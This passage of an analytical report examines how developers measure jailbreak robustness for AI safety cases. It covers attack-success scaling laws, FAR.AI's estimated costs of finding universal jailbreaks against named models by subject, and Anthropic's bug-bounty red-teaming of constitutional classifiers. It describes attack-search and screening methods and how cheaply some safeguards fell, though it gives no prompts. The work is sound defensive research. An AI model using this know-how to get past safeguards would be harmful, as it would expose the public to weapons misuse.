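where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each model. The two Claude figures imply a b of about 0.28, which means that every tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR@N) by almost half. Starting from 41% at 100 attempts, the formula gives 62% at 1,000 and 78% at 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues tested the law's forecasts by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000 (7,200 for attacks that used images or audio). The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were accurate for some systems with low final success rates, but consistently too low where the final rate was high. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety case because the developer would claim more robustness than the system has.

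The experiment also shows how grading errors can distort a curve. The program stopped attempting a request as soon as the automated grader reported a success. People then checked these successes and reclassified some as failures, so those requests counted as unbroken without having received their remaining attempts. This flattened the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 at large N, and Hughes and colleagues warn against reading the flattening as a limit on the attack.

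### SABER

Hughes and colleagues found their formula by looking at the data. Feng and colleagues derive a similar one from an assumption about how success rates vary between requests. Their method, SABER, has three steps:

1. Send each request n times, for example 100, and count the successes.
2. Fit a Beta distribution to the requests' underlying success rates.
3. Use the fitted distribution to calculate ASR@N for a larger N.

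A Beta distribution describes a spread of values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The important one here is α, which governs how many requests have rates close to zero. A smaller α means more very hard requests and slower growth. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, but their formula is clear.)

The fit accounts for requests that fail every attempt by chance. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% will fail all of 100 attempts about 60% of the time. SABER treats such a request as one of many whose success rates are low but unknown, whereas a naive forecast would set its rate to zero and predict that it will never succeed.

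The third step averages (1 − θ)ᴺ, the chance that a request with success rate θ survives N attempts, over the Beta distribution. At large N, the share of requests still unbroken is approximately

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant. The same relation holds at the n attempts that the developer has already made. Dividing one by the other removes C and leaves

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

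Suppose a developer has measured an ASR@100 of 20% and wants to predict the ASR@10,000. If α is 0.3, the formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.01^0.3, or about 80%. If α is 0.1, it gives about 50%.

Under a Beta distribution every request has some chance of breaking, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. In practice some requests may never break, for instance because a filter always catches them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests has a success rate of exactly zero, so ASR@N levels off below 100%. The table compares three invented systems, all with an ASR@100 of 20%.

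| Invented system | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 0.3% | 3% | 20% | 53% | 76% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.8% | 6% | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| α = 0.3, but 60% of requests never break | 1.0% | 7% | 20% | 30% | 35% |

The system that looks weakest at one attempt is the strongest at 10,000. The systems in the last two rows are also hard to distinguish with a normal test. In a test of 200 requests, their success rates of 6% and 7% at ten attempts differ by only two requests, yet an attacker would break half of all requests on one system after about 12,000 attempts and could never break half on the other.

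The table uses the full Beta calculation, which is why its first row ends at 76% and not 80%. The short formula is accurate only when β is small compared with n, and here β is about 91. Feng and colleagues usually found β below 2, on systems that were much easier to break. They give a correction for larger values, which a developer with a robust system is likely to need.

In their main test, Feng and colleagues fitted SABER to 100 attempts per request and predicted ASR@1000 for twelve combinations of attack, model and grader. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the naive forecast. (The introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the errors in the results table.) The largest error was six points: SABER predicted that all 1,000 attempts would fail for 17% of requests, but they failed for 11%. Nine of the twelve forecasts underestimated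 ASR@1000.

These results are good, but the systems tested were not robust. In all twelve combinations, the attack had succeeded on at least 72% of requests by 1,000 attempts. In several, the success rate was close to 100%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be wrong. A safety case would rely on SABER for a system where attacks succeed on few requests, and the main test includes no such system.

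SABER also gives a confidence interval, which reflects the uncertainty in α. If the interval for α ran from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast of 80% would become a range from 68% to 87%. The simplest version of this interval assumes that the Beta distribution is correct and that the measured ASR@n is exact, although with 159 requests a measured 20% is compatible with true rates from about 14% to 27%.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

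SABER cannot estimate α if no attempt has succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast even in that case by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to the prompt shows the harmful behaviour. If that chance is one in a million, an ordinary test will almost certainly not produce the behaviour. But someone with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear.

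Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than they test. They convert each tested prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extend the line to rarer prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line.

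In practice, −log p for the best prompt shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the best in 1,000 has one in 10,000, then −log p has fallen by a third. At that rate, the best prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked four Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

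The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The errors are this large partly because the line is fitted to only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can tilt it.

The forecast was too low 34% of the time, much better than the 72% for a simpler method that Jones and colleagues used for comparison. But it still can't be presented as a 95% upper bound, because such a bound should be too low at most 5% of the time.

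Most of these tests predicted the probability of one exact sentence, whereas a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of responses per prompt and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

A low maximum does not make a system safe at scale, because small chances add up over many prompts. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when starting from 1,000 prompts.

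These predictions assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive attackers, who do not change their prompts in response to the model's behavior. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, which may work for ordinary users but is a weak guide to people trying to get past the safeguards.

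### The disputes of 2026

A forecast can fail even within the range of its own data. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on three open models with a published defence. They fitted a Beta distribution with an extra allowance for requests on which no attempt ever succeeds.

| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted at 100 | Forecast for 1,000 |
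|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The forecasts for 1,000 attempts were lower than the success rates the researchers had already measured at 100, which is impossible because ASR@N cannot fall as N increases. They attribute the error to fitting a single Beta curve, which could not describe both the requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and the many that rarely or never did. They drew no conclusions about more than 100 attempts.

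Zhang and colleagues used a simpler fitting method than SABER's, so this is not a direct test of SABER's method. SABER's short formula returns the measured ASR@n when N equals n, whatever the value of α. With n = 100, it would therefore have matched the measured figures at 100 attempts exactly, but that match would be no evidence that the forecast holds at larger numbers of attempts.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law itself and proposes that the logarithms of the requests' success rates follow a bell curve. Such a distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the exponent rises as N grows. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then be too low at large N. Hughes and colleagues' inaccurate forecasts were too low, as were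 most of those in SABER's main test.

Biroli fitted several models to data from up to 100 variations of each request and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000. The new model's estimate of the share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both small open models tested. The Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 on one and almost 2 on the other. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the grader.

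However, Biroli collected 30,000 responses per request for the new model (300 to each of the 100 variations), three times as many as in the run that the model predicted. The result is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that a small test can replace a large one.

Researchers also disagree about what happens at very large N. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly, as a power of N, under ordinary repeated sampling, but exponentially when the attacker injects adversarial text into the prompt. If so, a forecast from one kind of attack could be far too low for another. Biroli suspects that the exponential part comes from the size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the rest of the curve describes that one request, and the chance that the model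 resists every attempt at a single request always falls exponentially. On one model, with a test set of 400 requests, only the hardest remained after only about 100 attempts.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another shape, a saturating exponential, which relates success to the attacker's computing resources and levels off at a ceiling. Developers have a reason to prefer a curve with a ceiling, because it implies that some requests are permanently safe, but short tests cannot establish that a ceiling exists. If 1,000 attempts at a request have all failed, the success rate may still be 0.3% (by the rule of three), and at that rate at least one attempt in 10,000 would almost certainly succeed.

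The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of formula. One of Biroli's two graders flagged 4.4% of responses as harmful, while the other flagged 0.3% of the same responses. When people checked a sample without seeing the graders' verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first grader's flags and 79% of the second's. False flags accumulate over repeated attempts because ASR@N counts a request as broken after a single reported success. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce an ASR@1000 of 63% on a system that never gave harmful help. Missed successes make the curve too low. If the grader misses half of them at random, an attacker needs only about half as many attempts as the curve suggests.

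### How far a curve can be cited

The published tests support forecasts up to about ten times as many attempts per request as the developer has made. Within that range, the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues had average errors of between one and five percentage points, mostly on systems that were easy to break. Beyond it, forecasts have larger errors or need much more data, and a developer should describe them as scenarios. Even within the range, forecasts are best guesses and have tended to be too low. A forecast that few requests will get past the safeguards is therefore weak support for releasing the system, though a forecast that many will is a good reason to strengthen the safeguards.

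A developer who wants to cite a forecast should make these checks first:

- Hide the last tenfold of the data. With 1,000 attempts per request, fit the curve to the first 100, predict the result at 1,000, and report the size and direction of the error.
- Fit more than one shape, and let the safety case depend on the highest forecast. A curve with a ceiling should never be the only one.
- Read the successes on the requests that broke last, since a few grader mistakes there can change the slope, and check a sample of the apparent failures as well. Requests on which the grader raised a false alarm should get their remaining attempts.
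- Use many requests. In Feng and colleagues' tests, cutting the number from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.
- Confirm that repeated attempts really are separate tries. If the system returns the same answer every time, 1,000 attempts amount to one.

Take the hypothetical attack program from earlier, which succeeded on 2%, 5% and 11% of 200 requests within 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. The forecast of 24% within 10,000 assumed that success would keep slightly more than doubling with each tenfold increase. Hughes and colleagues' power law, fitted to the same three figures, gives 19%. An honest claim would then read:

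> Our attack program succeeded on 11% of 200 requests within 1,000 attempts each. Two curves fitted to these results predict success on 19% and 24% of requests within 10,000 attempts, and we use the higher figure. When we fitted the same curves to only the first 100 attempts, they predicted 10% and 12.5% for 1,000 attempts, compared with the observed 11%. The forecast is not an upper bound. It applies only to this program, this version of the system and this grader, so it does not cover attackers who change their method.

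The claim also does not cover human red teamers, whose progress depends on hours of work rather than the number of prompts they send.

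## Dollar estimates from automated attack searches

Model providers charge for the text their models process, so an attacker who runs an automated search for a jailbreak pays for each attempt until one works. Testers can estimate the total by running such a search themselves. FAR.AI did this in June and July 2026 for its AI Security Leaderboard, estimating what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

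### How the search works

FAR.AI started with more than 60 known techniques and a program that combines them into candidate jailbreaks. The program can apply each candidate to any harmful request. FAR.AI drew 1,000 candidates at random from hundreds of millions of possible combinations, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice.

The requests cover five subject areas, with 72 in each. Running every candidate on all of them would take 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI used three stages and judged each subject area separately:

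1. Every candidate faces eight requests and has to succeed on at least four.
2. Candidates that pass face 24 new requests and have to succeed on at least half.
3. Candidates that pass again face all 72. Any that succeed on 75% or more count as universal jailbreaks.

The cheap first stage rejects few good candidates. If the grader made no mistakes, a candidate that truly works on 75% of requests would fail this stage less than 3% of the time.

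FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June, and Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini and none against Claude or GPT. The table gives its estimates of the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. An attacker who screens tries each candidate on eight requests and drops the failures, while one who doesn't screen gives every candidate a full test.

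| Model | Screens first? | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | yes | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5 | no | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | either | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
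| GPT-5.6 Sol | either | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Even the two weak models have no universal jailbreak listed for biology. Both companies seem to filter biology more heavily than most other subjects. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without any jailbreak, Grok's provider blocked more than 80% of them before the model produced any text, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. The grader may also be part of the reason, since it missed a third of the real successes in biology. The claim "Grok 4.5 costs about $100 to break" is true for chemistry but not for biology, so a cost claim has to name the subject.

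### The cost formula

FAR.AI calculates the expected cost as a product of four factors:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × penalty for near-duplicates.

**Price per attempt** is the average API bill for one prompt and its response. It depends on the provider's prices as well as the attack. If a company doubled its prices and changed nothing else, its model would look twice as robust.

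**Attempts per candidate** depends on the screen. Every candidate gets eight attempts. If it passes, the attacker continues to 103, which is enough to tell a method that works on 85% of requests from one that works on only 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger. If a share s of candidates pass the screen, the average is

8 + s × (103 − 8).

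**Candidates tried** is the size of the pool divided by the number of candidates that work. If 60 of 1,500 candidates work, a random search tries 25 on average to find one. FAR.AI counts borderline candidates as fractions, based on the chance that they would pass both the screen and the full test. A candidate with a measured success rate of exactly 75% counts as roughly a third of a success, and one at 90% counts as a full success.

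The **penalty for near-duplicates**, the least obvious factor, depends on how many techniques the working candidates share. Ten candidates with no discriminating technique in common get a penalty of 1. Ten that all use the same combination of techniques get a penalty of 10, because FAR.AI regards them as one idea repeated ten times.

In an invented example, each attempt costs five cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, 60 of 1,500 candidates work, and the penalty is 2. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate, at a cost of about 88 cents, and goes through 25 candidates. That comes to $22, which the penalty doubles to $44.

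The penalty is hard to justify for the attacker that FAR.AI describes, who draws candidates at random. If ten of 1,500 candidates work, that attacker needs the same number of draws on average to find one, whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters for other reasons, such as that the developer might block all ten with one fix, but that affects how long a jailbreak lasts rather than the cost of finding it. In a safety case, the penalty favours the developer because it can only raise the estimated cost.

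FAR.AI also uses a simpler measure, which is the total it spent on a model and subject divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The best-known figures probably come from this measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber and says that Grok and Gemini were each broken for under $300. In the table above, Grok's cyber figure is $206 and all of Gemini's are above $300. Cyber is supposedly Grok's weakest subject, but it has the highest cost of the four subjects in which the table lists a Grok jailbreak. The launch post also describes a $58 attack that got harmful information from Grok in every subject, which is consistent with the table only if the attack fell short of the 75% bar in biology. Anyone who cites one of these figures should say which measure it comes from.

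Both measures count only the model's API charges. They exclude the attacker's labour, the cost of building the tools, and accounts lost to bans, and they assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's program and a way to judge the answers. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct. A novice who paid $102 for a chemical jailbreak would have a method that reliably gets detailed answers, but might not be able to tell which answers are correct.

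### What ">$14,200" means

When no candidate works, the formula divides by zero. FAR.AI avoids this by setting the number of working candidates to three, following the rule of three. With 1,500 candidates, a random search would then try 500 on average to find one that works. FAR.AI reports the result as ">$14.2k" and says it is 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find it.

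The calculation does not support that statement, because it concerns an average. Some attackers get lucky early. Suppose that 3 in 1,000 candidates work, the highest rate that 1,000 failures leave plausible. An attacker needs 333 tries on average, but the chance of success within the first 33 is

1 − 0.997³³ ≈ 0.09.

About one attacker in eleven would succeed for a tenth of the average cost or less, which is roughly $1,400 if the average is $14,200. Almost two-thirds would spend less than the average, because a few very long searches pull it up. The average is therefore not a cost threshold, since any attacker might succeed for less. A developer who wants a threshold could choose an acceptable chance of success, such as 1%, and report the budget at which an attacker would reach it. If each try has a 3 in 1,000 chance of success, three tries give an attacker almost a 1% chance.

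The rule of three also requires random draws from the pool in question. FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates meet this condition, but one person chose the other 500, so their failure does not bound what a different expert would find. Counting only the random candidates would lower the average from 500 candidates to 333, and the $14,200 to about $9,500.

FAR.AI gives the same figure, $14,200, for every model and subject without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens. But the price per attempt differs between models, and the number of attempts per candidate depends on whether the attacker screens. FAR.AI describes the figure as a 95% "statistical ceiling" but does not explain in its derivation why the ceiling should be the same in every case.

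FAR.AI's own sensitivity checks offer a clue. When it varied the length of the screen from one attempt to 30, the ceiling stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. If nearly every candidate failed the screen, as one would expect on a robust model, a screen 30 times as long should make the search almost 30 times as expensive. The figures make sense if FAR.AI assumed instead that nearly every candidate passes and gets the full 103 attempts, at about 28 cents each:

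$0.28 × 103 × 500 ≈ $14,400.

That describes an attacker who doesn't screen candidates. An attacker who drops each failing candidate after eight attempts would pay about 8/103 as much, or $1,100. Savings on that scale are realistic, since screening cut the estimates for Grok and Gemini by factors of about 5 to 11. If this reading is right, the bound for a sensible attacker is less than a tenth of the published one, even before allowing for luck.

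A single harmful answer can be cheap to get even when a universal jailbreak is expensive. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak. Grok gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. The GPT-5.6 Sol answer was to a cyber request, though the grader may have flagged it wrongly. A universal jailbreak for that model in cyber supposedly costs more than $14,200. The leaderboard does not estimate the cost to an attacker who needs only one answer.

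For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search supports a narrower claim than the dollar figure implies. We can be 95% confident that, in mid-July 2026, fewer than 3 in 1,000 random combinations of these techniques would have passed FAR.AI's test for a universal jailbreak in any given subject. This is still a strong result, given how many combinations passed against Grok.

### Random and expert-guided candidates

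The expert's choices were far more successful than the random ones.

| Model | Random candidates that worked | Expert-guided candidates that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |

An attacker would need to try about 56 random candidates on average to find one that works against Gemini, but only about two of the expert's. The expert's only advantage was knowing which techniques usually work, since the expert did not refine the attacks using Gemini's responses. FAR.AI limited that advantage by requiring an even spread across 23 basic strategies, whereas a real expert would concentrate on the best few.

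FAR.AI's estimates combine the two pools, so they describe an attacker who takes two-thirds of the candidates at random and a third from an expert, which few real attackers would do. Based on the shares in the table, an attacker with only random candidates would have to try about nine times as many against Gemini as the combined pool implies, and one with only the expert's candidates would need about a third as many. With the same model, date, grader and success threshold, the cost therefore differs by a factor of 25 depending on who picks the candidates. A developer who reports a dollar figure without describing the attack process omits what affects that figure most.

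The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which FAR.AI considered too expensive to run across so many candidates. FAR.AI acknowledges that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with the best results.

### A minimum bar

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests models against the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known attacks that a model should resist and that other developers already defend against. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that its competitors have. Passing shows only that the model withstood these attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as "a floor, not a clean bill of health." FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. Its head, Adam Gleave, said on The Cognitive Revolution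 podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one.

This makes the leaderboard more useful for rejecting a safety case than for supporting one. If a developer claims that a novice needs $10,000 to break its model, and FAR.AI's program does it for about $100, the developer has to explain why novices could not get a similar program. The explanation would have to be strong, because according to FAR.AI, anyone can find some of the techniques in about 15 minutes with an ordinary web search. A developer whose model passes has met one necessary condition but still needs evidence about stronger attackers.

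FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear. Some newer public comparisons do not use dollars. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, each covering 54 models, and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, and includes a test of refusals under common attack techniques. Neither result can be converted into a dollar cost like FAR.AI's, because that requires prices and a rule for when an attacker has found a reusable method.

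### Relative costs

FAR.AI says the estimates allow a meaningful comparison between models for attackers without its tools, but do not give an absolute price. Its sensitivity checks support this. Changing only the screen moved Gemini's median cost across the five subjects from $285 to $3,300, and Grok's from $120 to $925, but Gemini always cost 2.3 to 3.6 times as much as Grok. A developer can therefore support the claim "at least twice as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, using this search" much better than a dollar figure for either model.

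Some of that ratio may reflect API prices rather than safeguards. Counting attempts instead of dollars would remove this effect. The claim of a "more than a hundredfold" gap between the best and worst models is less reliable than the ratio between Grok and Gemini, because one of its two figures is the $14,200 ceiling. Even if that ceiling is taken at face value, the gap is about 87-fold, since Grok's median cost with screening is $164.

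A developer can also compare a model with and without a defence. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before answering. To measure how much harder this made an attack, they divided the average effort per harmful request by the share of requests on which the attack succeeded:

cost per success = average effort ÷ success rate.

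An attack that takes ten turns of conversation per request and succeeds on 20% of requests needs 50 turns per success on average. Dividing this figure for the defended model by the figure for the undefended one gives a multiplier. Miah and colleagues calculated it for seven attack methods and several defences, using 120 harmful requests. The results vary widely, as three of the defences show.

| Defence | Lowest multiplier | Highest multiplier |
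|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 3.1 | 122 |
| STAIR | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| NBF | 1.1 | 31 |

NBF, a filter that scores the conversation so far, made one attack 31 times as expensive but barely raised the cost of another. A developer who had tested only the first attack could truthfully report the 31-fold figure, even though an attacker could use the second for little more than it would cost without the filter.

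The largest multipliers are the least certain because they come from very few successes. TRACE's figure of 122 is based on a success rate of 1.7%, or two requests out of 120. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.9%, and that uncertainty alone means the multiplier could be anywhere from roughly 35 to 1,000. A defence that stopped the attack on every request would have no finite multiplier, and the developer would again have to estimate a bound from zero successes.

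The effort is measured in turns, attempts or rounds of search, depending on the attack, so the multipliers do not show which attack is cheapest against the defended model. This is a serious gap because attackers care about the cheapest route. Suppose one attack costs $1 on an undefended model and another costs $50. A defence that makes the first 100 times as expensive and does nothing about the second raises the attacker's cost from $1 to $50. The developer could report a hundredfold improvement against the first attack, or an average multiplier of about 50, but neither figure would show that an attack still costs only $50. To support a cost threshold, the developer needs the absolute cost of each attack in the same unit, and can claim no more than the lowest of those costs.

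## Hours of human red teaming and bug bounties

Automated searches like FAR.AI's leave out attacks that adapt to a refusal. People routinely adapt their attacks, so developers also pay human red teams and report how long they worked, how many queries they sent and what they found. Many red teamers take part through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. Two studies from Anthropic describe such programmes in unusual detail.

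### The 2025 campaign

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that screened prompts and responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They recruited red teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. The group ranged from university professors and experienced contractors to newcomers. Only about 183 became active, which required at least 15 queries, with at least three of them blocked.

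Participants had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten harmful questions. A grader compared each answer with the same model's answer without safeguards, and accepted it if it scored at least half as high for detail. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got answered, and $95,000 in total.

The rules helped the attackers in some ways. Anthropic explained how the system worked, and for most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again. A novice who wanted a weapon would have no expert grader to tell them which answers were good.

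None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model's answers, though nine contained such answers to more than six. No report matched the unprotected model's full detail on more than five questions, and the most successful participant matched it on six across all their reports.

Participants were rewarded for satisfying the grader, and some found this easier than beating the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the safeguards worked better than those scores imply, but some of the logged hours went into exploiting the grader. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that participants had little reason to look for more powerful attacks, because an answer earned its reward at half detail.

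One report from this campaign appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. A safety case can exclude this report only if its claim is limited to the classifiers, because an attacker could exploit a software error just as well as a classifier's mistake.

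The tested system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that refused far less and blocked 95% of automated attacks in testing. The paper's two best-known results, thousands of hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak and only 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals, therefore describe different systems.

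### How a log becomes a number of hours

Sharma and colleagues did not observe participants working, so they estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided each person's log into intervals of equal length, counted the intervals with any activity, and multiplied that count by the interval length. They then calibrated the result against participants' own estimates, collected in surveys that paid $50 regardless of the answer. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary gives a cautious "over 3,000 hours", which is sensible because, as Sharma and colleagues note, self-reports may inflate the estimate.

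An hour in such a log can represent very different amounts of human work. A single prompt counts as a whole interval, a script left running overnight counts as eight hours, and an evening spent working on the problem on paper isn't counted. In the later study, the final campaign logged 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, which suggests that scripts sent a good share of them.

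Discovery times come from participants, who report how long each jailbreak took them to develop when they submit it. These figures cover only the people who succeeded, and depend on their memory and honesty.

### Vulnerabilities per query

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The first was an updated version of the 2025 design, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses. The second used an exchange classifier, which reads each response together with its prompt. The third and fourth also used exchange classifiers, but reduced compute by sending only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier.

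There were now eight target questions. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that drew answers to at least six of them, with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Because the campaigns differed in size, Cunningham and colleagues used vulnerabilities per query as their main measure of robustness.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Reported discovery time |
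|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 27 hours (average of four universal jailbreaks) |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 100 hours (one universal jailbreak) |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 33 hours (average of high-risk vulnerabilities) |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 30 hours (one high-risk vulnerability) |

The first two rates differ by a factor of 2.1 (the paper's introduction says 2.2), but this apparent improvement is based on 13 events for one rate and 2 for the other.

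Suppose the two systems were equally robust. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. We would expect 3.7 of them, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is

0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

A gap this large in favour of the new system would appear by chance about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 19, so the data are compatible with the old system being twice as robust as the new one or much less robust.

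The same calculation for the production system, whose rate is almost four times lower than the first system's, gives a 15% chance. The evidence is stronger if we combine the three newer systems, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they and the first system were equally robust, a split this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This gives some support to the shared design, but I chose the grouping after seeing the results, so the 4.5% figure overstates the evidence.

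All of these figures treat queries as independent, but queries within one person's campaign are not, so the real uncertainty is wider. Before the two-stage campaign, Anthropic also changed the rules. It stopped charging queries to participants' credits, gave them sample questions with the grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions, and cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of them. Free queries encourage people to send more, which lowers the rate per query even if the safeguards stay the same. Lower rewards for partial success may discourage people from reporting an attack that answers six questions, although it would count as a high-risk vulnerability. The sample questions probably raised the rate by making participants more effective.

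The discovery times don't show which systems are more robust either. The 100 hours come from a single person. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, but that system had only one discovery. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

### No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours

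Participants in the production campaign found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half detail. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three again, with hours in place of attempts:

r ≈ 3 / 1,736, or about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours.

(The rounded figure of 1,700 hours gives one per 570 hours.) This is an upper bound at 95% confidence. If the logs overstate the effort by a factor of two, the bound rises to one per 290 hours.

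The rate of one per 580 hours is an average, like FAR.AI's $14,200, so an individual attacker may need far less time. At that rate, someone who works for 40 hours has a 7% chance of success, and if 15 people each do so, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Participants in the same campaign spent 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it reported spending only 30 hours. A claim that such an attack takes at least 40 hours would therefore have been wrong.

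The constant rate is a doubtful assumption, because people learn as they go. Suppose nobody can break a system in fewer than 50 hours, but any competent person can in 60. If 174 people spend 10 hours each, they log 1,740 hours and find nothing, and the calculation produces the same reassuring bound. Yet one persistent attacker would break the system in a week and a half of full-time work. A total is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how the hours were spread across people. In the 2025 campaign, 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 each. That is slightly less than the 27 hours that successful participants later needed against the last-generation system. The systems differed, but many people may have stopped too early.

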